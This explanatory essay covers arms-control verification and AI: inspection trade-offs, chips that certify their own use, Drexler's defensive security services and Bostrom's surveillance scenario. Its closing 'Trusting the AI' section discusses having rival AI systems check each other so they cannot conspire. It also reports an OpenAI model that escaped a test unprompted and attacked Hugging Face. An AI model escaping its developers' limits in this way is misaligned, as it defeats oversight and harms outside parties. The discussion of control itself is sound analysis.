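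The same fact can prove compliance and help an attacker. Suppose a state has 300 silos but only 200 missiles. An attacker that fires two warheads at each silo needs 600 if it doesn't know which silos are empty. If the state opened every silo to prove that it had only 200 missiles, the attacker would need only 400. Opening ten silos a year, chosen by the rival, would save the attacker only about seven warheads. China may face this choice with the 320 new silos described in *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), because outsiders don't know how many contain missiles.

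Vaynman expects new technology to have mixed effects. Satellites make agreement easier when states can use them to check a limit without the other side's permission, because the agreement then reveals nothing new. Tools that collect only an agreed kind of information also help, but a state may have to show its rival how such a tool works, and those details may be secret too. Technology that helps states hide things makes agreement harder, because their rivals then need more access. AI has all three effects, and it can help states hide things by running decoys and faking radio traffic.

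Some weapons are easier to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe illustrated their conditions for successful arms control by comparing missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is a large, fixed structure with no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets. The difficulty of inspecting such factories is one reason the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system, although governments also disagreed about export controls and defensive research.

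AI is harder to monitor than missile silos but easier to monitor than fermenters that could make biological weapons. A big data center is hard to hide, but an inspector who examined the computing done there closely enough to identify a banned project might also see commercial products, intelligence analysis and military research.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

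The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three random visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. Seismologists could not say which chance was good enough, because that depended on how dangerous a few hidden tests would be and how much a government minded foreign inspectors.

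Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses this dispute in *Proving the Negative* (2026) as a warning about agreements on AI. His example is a US–China agreement to declare any AI training run above a certain size. He argues that better analysis can make such an agreement harder to reach, because software that detects violations can also reveal other things from the same data. For instance, regular reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The rival can also store the data and analyze it again years later with better AI.

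Better AI monitoring could make a state less willing to sign an arms agreement, even if it reduces the access its rival needs. Suppose that avoiding an arms race is worth 10 to a state, and that its rival needs access to 60 percent of its facilities to be confident of catching cheating. If the state loses 1.5 from the information revealed by each 10 percent, it loses 9 in total and should sign. Now suppose that better AI lets the rival catch cheating with access to only 30 percent, but also lets it learn much more from what it sees, so the state loses 4 for each 10 percent. It now loses 12 in total and should refuse.

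Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government then use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In the test ban debate, opponents pointed out that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but people disagreed about how practical it was, so opponents could assume the worst.

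His argument shows that better monitoring can shrink the room for agreement, but not that it usually does. Better monitoring seems to have helped later negotiations over test bans. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing a monitoring system, and in 1996 governments drew up a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its network of sensors has since detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty has not entered into force because several governments, including those of the United States and China, have not ratified it, but the limits of seismic monitoring are no longer the main obstacle. Records of AI training, however, might reveal far more about military secrets than seismic waves do.

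### Revealing one fact

Structured transparency can make this trade-off less severe by revealing one agreed fact to an agreed party and keeping everything else hidden. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog at an airport shows police whether a bag contains explosives but nothing else about its contents.

Arms inspectors have used tools of this kind for decades. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector without opening them.

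Cryptographers have gone further with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. In 2014 researchers at Princeton adapted the idea to warheads. Their method lets inspectors check whether a warhead is identical to one they already accept as genuine, without learning its design. The owner fires neutrons through each warhead at a screen of detectors. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at some point, the owner secretly starts that detector at 700, so that it finishes at 1,000. An identical warhead gives 1,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about its shape, while a fake gives other totals.

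The owner could cheat by adjusting the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes with which warhead. They catch a cheat half the time in one round and 97 percent of the time over five. In 2016 the researchers made a version of this work on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it on real warheads.

### Chips that report on themselves

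*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Each advanced chip would contain a small extra processor, sealed in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could certify, for example, that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size. A foreign government could check the certificate without seeing the data or the model.

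Parts of this exist, but nobody has built the international version. Some of Nvidia's data center chips can already certify that they are running in a protected mode, which companies use to keep data private in the cloud. However, manufacturers designed such features for customers, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that the features would withstand a government determined to break them.

Rivals would have to trust the design. China might suspect a hidden weakness in an American chip, much as cryptographers have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening encryption standards. The two countries could design the processor together, or each could design its own. In the second case, every chip would contain both processors and shut down if their results differed.

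They would also have to trust the chip factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random one in every thousand finished chips. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, this would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and with 5,000 chips the chance would be 99 percent. But they note that a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model, which the sample would have a 0.1 percent chance of including. Sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large secret project than at preventing theft.

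Governments would still need a register of chips, factories and data centers to make sure nobody was training a banned model on unmonitored hardware, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips without the extra processor. A limit on computing power also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors can measure neutrons in a way that experts everywhere accept, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

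Daley wants engineers to test how much such tools reveal when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other intelligence. He cites work that has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think anyone has shown that a whole system could prevent leaks to a hostile government.

### When does monitoring reassure?

Monitoring is safest when it helps a rival count weapons but not target them. Russia's total number of mobile launchers stays relevant for months, while a moving launcher's position is of little use to an attacker after an hour. New START used this difference by requiring Russia to declare how many mobile launchers belonged to each base, but not when they went out on patrol. Morić and Korda would keep this distinction by letting Russia remove the identifying marks from launchers leaving a base.

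Monitoring is riskier for a state with few weapons, because each one that its rival finds matters more. China has long treated secrecy about its forces as protection and suspected that arms control was a way to hold it back. Morić and Korda think China may become more open as it grows more confident that its forces would survive an attack. If so, its build-up could eventually make it more willing to accept monitoring, although the build-up alarms the United States in the meantime.

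Monitoring also has to give the other side enough warning to respond. Building hundreds of silos takes years, so a rival that spots them early has time to act. But Daley notes that catching a banned AI training run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late, so he would have chips report during training. He also doubts that a country in the lead would agree to give any warning if it expected its lead to become permanent.

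AI satellite monitoring becomes dangerous when it is nearly continuous. Morić and Korda hope that satellites will one day watch all the traffic around warhead stores, which would quickly reveal any attempt to move weapons to their launchers. Such satellites could probably also follow launchers from their garrisons to their hiding places. The two sides could agree to share only day-old images, which would still let them count launchers, but the agreement wouldn't cover the live images each side gets from its own satellites.

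## Could AI-run security services protect everyone without threatening anyone?

Monitoring can warn a state that a rival is preparing to attack, but it can't stop the attack. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler addressed the problem that nominally defensive systems have offensive uses. He proposed using AI to provide "impartial, genuinely defensive security services" that would detect and block physical threats from anyone.

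Drexler was mainly answering a different fear, that a superintelligent AI with goals of its own could take over the world. He argued that such an AI would have to be far more capable than everything opposing it, so superintelligence alone would not be enough if people had already used equally capable AI to build defenses. Defenses that strong should also stop an army, so the proposal applies to rival states as well.

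### Drexler's four steps

The work would begin with a design contest. Some AI systems would play attackers and look for ways to defeat a proposed defense, while others improved it. The simulations would let attackers use even weapons that might not work in reality, but would give defenders far more equipment. Drexler wanted the contest to explore designs for nearly everything that advanced technology could make possible.

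People would then deploy the winning defenses before anyone had built the weapons they were meant to stop, and in larger numbers than seemed necessary from the contest results.

The services would then monitor physical capabilities closely enough to set a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy state or group could do. If a country had bought enough motors for 10,000 drones, the services would only need to be able to stop 10,000 drones. They would not need to know how many the country had built or judge its intentions.

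Finally, the services would use ample resources to block threats. Crude measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on what people could own, but Drexler thought well-designed ones could be milder.

He called this an abstract sketch and set aside how governments would come to agree on it and what laws and constitutions the services would enforce. But he preferred it to building a single AI to run the world according to human values. He argued that nobody could define those values in a way everyone accepted, and that powerful states would probably act to stop the project before it succeeded.

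### Out-building the attacker

A world safe from attack may not need technology that favors defense, because AI could make it possible to build far more defenses than anyone has weapons to attack them with. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) calls the common view to the contrary misleading, because it assumes that both sides deploy attack and defense forces on roughly the same scale.

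If the offense-defense ratio *r* is only 0.1, offsetting 40 units of attack forces takes 400 units of defense, but AI-run factories could make that much defense affordable.

Cheap production isn't enough by itself, because it helps the attacker too. If two states have equal military budgets, and each spends a share *s* on attack forces and the rest on defense, both are safe when *s* ≤ *r*(1 − *s*), or

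*s* ≤ *r*/(1 + *r*)

With *r* = 3, each state could safely spend up to 75 percent of its budget on attack forces. With *r* = 0.1 the limit is about 9 percent, and with *r* = 0.01 it is about 1 percent. Larger budgets on both sides don't change these limits. The worse the technology is for defenders, the more closely each state has to check what the other is building. Drexler accepts this and always pairs large defensive deployments with verification.

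A large stock of defenses gives a state time to respond if a rival breaks the agreement. Suppose *r* is 0.1 and each state can build 100 units a month. A has 4,000 units of defense, enough to hold off 400 units of attack forces. If B has no attack forces and switches all its factories to making them, it will pass 400 in four months. Putting all of A's factories into defense would add only about two weeks. If A started with 1,000 units instead, it would have little more than a month, even with all its factories building defenses. A would have to use that time to make B stop or to build attack forces of its own, which would restart the race.

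Nuclear missiles are the hardest case. Under the Congressional Budget Office's assumptions, interceptors in orbit cost about $70 billion for each missile they can engage. If the cost rose in proportion, engaging 300 missiles launched together would cost $21 trillion. If costs fell a hundredfold, the total would be $210 billion, which a rich country could afford. But missiles and decoys would become cheaper too, so an attacker could build more of them unless an agreement limited their numbers.

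### The payoff matrix

Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, presents the choice between defense and domination as a game. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler argues that leaders see only the bottom right cell as realistic. They assume that nobody can build defenses good enough for mutual security, and that no state will accept being dominated. He says they would choose to cooperate if they had confidence in each other and learned that such defenses were feasible.

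Taken literally, his numbers do not support this. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination and each side has an even chance of winning the race, A gets an average of 0 by also seeking domination and −100 by cooperating. A does better by seeking domination in both cases, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, which mutual confidence alone doesn't solve.

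Verification can change the game if it reveals a rival's switch in time to answer it. Let *q* be the chance of this, and assume that a timely answer turns one-sided domination into a race worth 0. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*, A gets 95*p* − 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) on average by cooperating and 100*p*(1 − *q*) by seeking domination. Cooperating is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 100(1 − *q*)/95

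| Chance of a timely answer (*q*) | How sure A must be that B will cooperate (*p*) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Never sure enough |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 5% |

If A has less than a 5 percent chance of getting a timely answer, no amount of trust in B is enough for it to cooperate. At 80 percent, A can cooperate even if it thinks B will probably cheat. The table assumes that A can still respond effectively once it notices B cheating, and a large stock of defenses would help give it time to do so.

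A government that disliked the gamble might value the race at −50 instead of 0. With a 50 percent chance of a timely answer, it would then need to be only 26 percent sure of B. Drexler expects leaders to become more worried about the race as they realize how little they can know about its outcome.

The narrow gap between 95 and 100 also needs justifying. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler argues that advanced AI could multiply the world's resources about a thousandfold, so getting a share at all would matter much more than whether that share was 50 or 90 percent. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of resources is worth the same.

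On that scale, growth does not shrink the gain from taking a bigger share, as he acknowledges in a note about the limits of such scales, but it does raise how much a state risks by trying. Suppose two states each hold half the world's resources, and one considers a war that would leave it with 90 percent of the total if it won and a tenth of today's total if it lost. Without growth, the war is worth fighting if the chance of losing is below about 27 percent. If peace or victory would bring thousandfold growth but defeat would not, the chance of losing has to be below about 6 percent.

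This works for leaders who want wealth. Drexler concedes that some leaders may also value crushing an adversary or recovering "sacred national soil", and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. If domination were worth 150 instead of 100, a state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was cooperating, unless the chance of a timely response was at least 37 percent.

### A late pivot

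Drexler considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop racing now, so in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he describes a "pivot" late in the race. Researchers first study defensive systems and discuss them unofficially with experts from rival countries. As the race becomes more frightening, leaders look for alternatives and find these plans ready. They then agree on verification and shift the factories and AI systems they built for the race to defense. In the end, the great powers remain independent, but their remaining quarrels no longer threaten anyone's survival.

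Arms makers and military laboratories would have plenty of work under this plan, so they would have less reason to oppose it than ordinary disarmament. Preparing for it also costs little, and a government can pay for studies of defensive systems without changing its policy or trusting its rival.

A weakness is that factories could be able to produce weapons at enormous speed before the defenses are in place. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, expects secure software to arrive first, followed by tools for structured transparency, then vast manufacturing capacity, and finally the overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems, which depends on all the others.

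Drexler also warns that a state that believed it was losing might use nuclear weapons. For example, it could detonate one high above the sea so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecked data centers hundreds of kilometers inland without directly killing anyone. He relies partly on uncertainty to prevent this, since no state can be sure whether it will win or lose. But a frightened government may act on a guess, as Germany's leaders arguably did in 1914.

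If only one rival recognizes that defense is feasible, Drexler wants it to press the other to cooperate, which he calls coercive cooperation. He borrows Schelling's distinction between threatening a punishment and warning of what will happen anyway. Telling a rival that an unrestrained race could destroy both countries is a warning, and he thinks it would be more believable and less provocative than a threat.

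He adds that if a rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused it, this would suggest possible hostile intent, and arming further would be a natural response. This reasoning is risky, much like Acheson's argument that only a guilty state would fear NATO. A government might refuse because it distrusted the inspectors or suspected a flaw in the design, and to other states its refusal would look the same as a hostile one.

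### A half-built shield

Even if both states agreed to build defenses, they could be in more danger partway through than at the start. Suppose each has 300 warheads, a first strike destroys 90 percent of the other side's, and each interceptor stops one warhead aimed at a city. With no interceptors, the victim of a first strike can still land 30 warheads. With 30 interceptors on each side, whoever strikes first can stop everything the other has left, while whoever waits could be hit by as many as 270. The temptation to strike first lasts until each side has nearly 300 interceptors, even if both build at the same pace.

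Drexler writes that advanced AI could help find a safe path and that the steps must build confidence, but he does not say what they would be. One option is to protect missiles and command posts before cities, so that retaliation stays possible for as long as states need it. Another is to cut warheads first. If each side had only 30 warheads, the dangerous interval would run from 3 interceptors to 30, and states with fast factories could get through it quickly. Cutting that far would require each state to trust that the other hadn't hidden any warheads.

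### The Baruch Plan and Reagan's offer

American governments have twice proposed something similar. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Inspection would have been fairly simple, because any national plant for making bomb material would have been a violation in itself. The American report that Baruch adapted had suggested spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have some too.

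The United States, which had about ten bombs, would give them up only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted states to destroy their bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Baruch also insisted that no government should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and Moscow expected to be outvoted. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb, so better terms might not have changed his mind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

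At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union eliminate their ballistic missiles over ten years and then be free to deploy missile defenses, which the United States would share. He described the defenses as insurance in case someone cheated. The order made sense, since defenses built after the missiles were gone could not give anyone a reason to strike first.

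Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment or machinery for dairies. He also wanted research on the shield confined to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Even if Reagan was sincere, later presidents might not have kept the promise, and showing the Soviets exactly how the shield worked would also have shown them a good deal about how to defeat it.

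AI could partly answer Gorbachev's objection by letting each country design and build its own defenses instead of relying on a rival to share them. Both countries would need comparable AI and factories. The United States currently restricts China's access to advanced chips, so if it offered to share its defenses, Chinese leaders could cite those restrictions as a reason to doubt the offer, as Gorbachev cited the dairy equipment.

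### Force and control

Drexler's writing suggests two kinds of security service. In his 2024 and 2025 essays, great powers keep their autonomy and run their own defenses, with verification between them. These defenses only have to stop incoming weapons. In 2019, he described impartial services that would forestall threats whatever hostile actors wanted. If that meant closing or destroying a weapons factory inside an unwilling country, the service would need forces that could also attack a country that had done nothing wrong.

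Some dangers, such as engineered viruses, can't be shot down and seem to require this more intrusive kind. In a note to *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order) worldwide and step in to stop anyone from making a pandemic organism. He admits that such power "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". A less intrusive version would build the check into the synthesis machines so that they would not make certain sequences, though somebody would still have to decide which sequences to ban.

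One way to prevent abuse is to require several parties to agree before the system can act, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) raises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each independently approves 10 percent of abusive requests and 90 percent of legitimate ones. If all five must approve, the system would act on 1 in 100,000 abusive requests but only about 59 percent of legitimate ones.

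| Keys needed | Abusive requests that go ahead | Legitimate requests that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 41% | Nearly all |
| Three | 0.9% | 99% |
| Five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three keys looks best, but only if the governments decide independently. If three of them are allies who always vote together, 10 percent of abusive requests go ahead and the other two governments have no say. Moscow feared being outvoted in this way in 1946. Giving every great power a veto would protect each of them from the others, but the service could then never act against a great power.

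### Watching weapons and watching people

Surveillance of factories and stockpiles need not mean surveillance of everyone, but Bostrom describes a case in which it might have to. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million were willing to use one, about 8,000 people worldwide would be, and some of them would not care about being punished. Controlling the materials would be hopeless. He concludes that governments could survive such a discovery only if they could watch people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack.

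To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

False alarms would be a huge problem. Suppose the software flags 99 percent of the 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false alarm rate no higher than about 0.01 percent.

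Bostrom also warns that such a system could help despots prevent rebellion, and that people who know they are always on record may stop saying anything unusual. A system built for emergencies and left on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which whoever took power next could switch on. His main reason for considering it anyway is that building such a system takes years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. Building one carefully in calm times might also prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He does not say which side of the argument is stronger.

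His most relevant conclusion for the security dilemma is that domestic surveillance does little to stop states from threatening each other. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify. But he points out that the bloodiest wars depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people, and he thinks stronger control at home could just as easily make rivalry between states worse.

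*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom posted on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that nobody has presented data showing that small groups are becoming steadily more destructive, as his argument requires. It also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that it is unreasonable to be confident that Bostrom is wrong. He looks for a response that would keep liberal institutions, and sketches the idea of "provably beneficial surveillance".

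Governments are already expanding AI surveillance for more ordinary reasons. On November 16, 2026, Hong Kong added facial recognition to its police camera network. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* reports that the network has about 5,000 cameras, that the police plan to have 60,000 by 2028, and that they credit it with helping to make more than 2,800 arrests. The police commissioner promised that the system "won't be abused". But critics say the national security law Hong Kong has had since 2020 has silenced dissent, and the police can use the same cameras to find protesters as well as thieves.

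Democracies are extending such tools too. Britain plans to use live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events to find people who have overstayed their visas, which is a civil matter, according to the Romanian news report *Marea Britanie introduce recunoașterea facială în gări și la evenimente publice* (Cotidianul). In the United States, the company Flock sold cameras to read license plates. Bondank (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's commentary *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, says the resulting system can track dissenters. Epstein (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, says companies are combining Americans' personal data into huge government databases and agencies use location data to follow people at protests. Both American accounts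 come from campaigners, but the two organizations have different political traditions and describe similar dangers.

Existing legal limits on surveillance have gaps. In 2024 the European Union banned police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. CILIP's *Summaries* (2026), from a journal on policing and civil rights, describes how courts, regulators and notification rules are supposed to control covert surveillance in Germany. But many targets never learn that the police watched them, and oversight bodies lack resources. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules, and those agencies would probably help run any system for detecting foreign threats.

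The risk of abuse depends on what the sensors can see. A satellite that counts missile factories is of little use for following a protester, but a system that monitors every biology laboratory necessarily monitors the people who work there. A new government would also find it harder to remove restrictions built into the equipment than to break a police commissioner's promise.

### Trusting the AI

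In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that safe results do not require trustworthy AI. Institutions already do complicated work with unreliable people by dividing it into limited tasks and having people check each other. He suggests having competing AI systems propose plans, other systems criticize those plans, and humans choose among them, so that the process doesn't depend on any single system. He thinks it would be hard for systems trained differently and given opposing roles to conspire.

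Using several checkers is a good way to catch ordinary errors and many deliberate ones, but the checkers might share a weakness, as sensors and interceptors can. If one trick had a 5 percent chance of fooling them all, adding more checkers with the same weakness would not bring the risk below 5 percent.

Recent AI systems have also broken out of the limits their developers set. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes an OpenAI model that escaped from a test without instruction and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A defensive service would have interceptors, so a similar failure could look like an attack by the service's owner.

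The design contest could alarm rivals before anyone had built a defense. The attacking side has to invent new weapons to find out what a defense must stop, so a country that ran the contest alone would end up with a large collection of weapon designs. Rivals could run it together and each see that the defenses worked, but both would then have the designs. If each country instead kept its attack designs secret and showed only its defenses, the other would have to trust its claims about what those defenses could stop.
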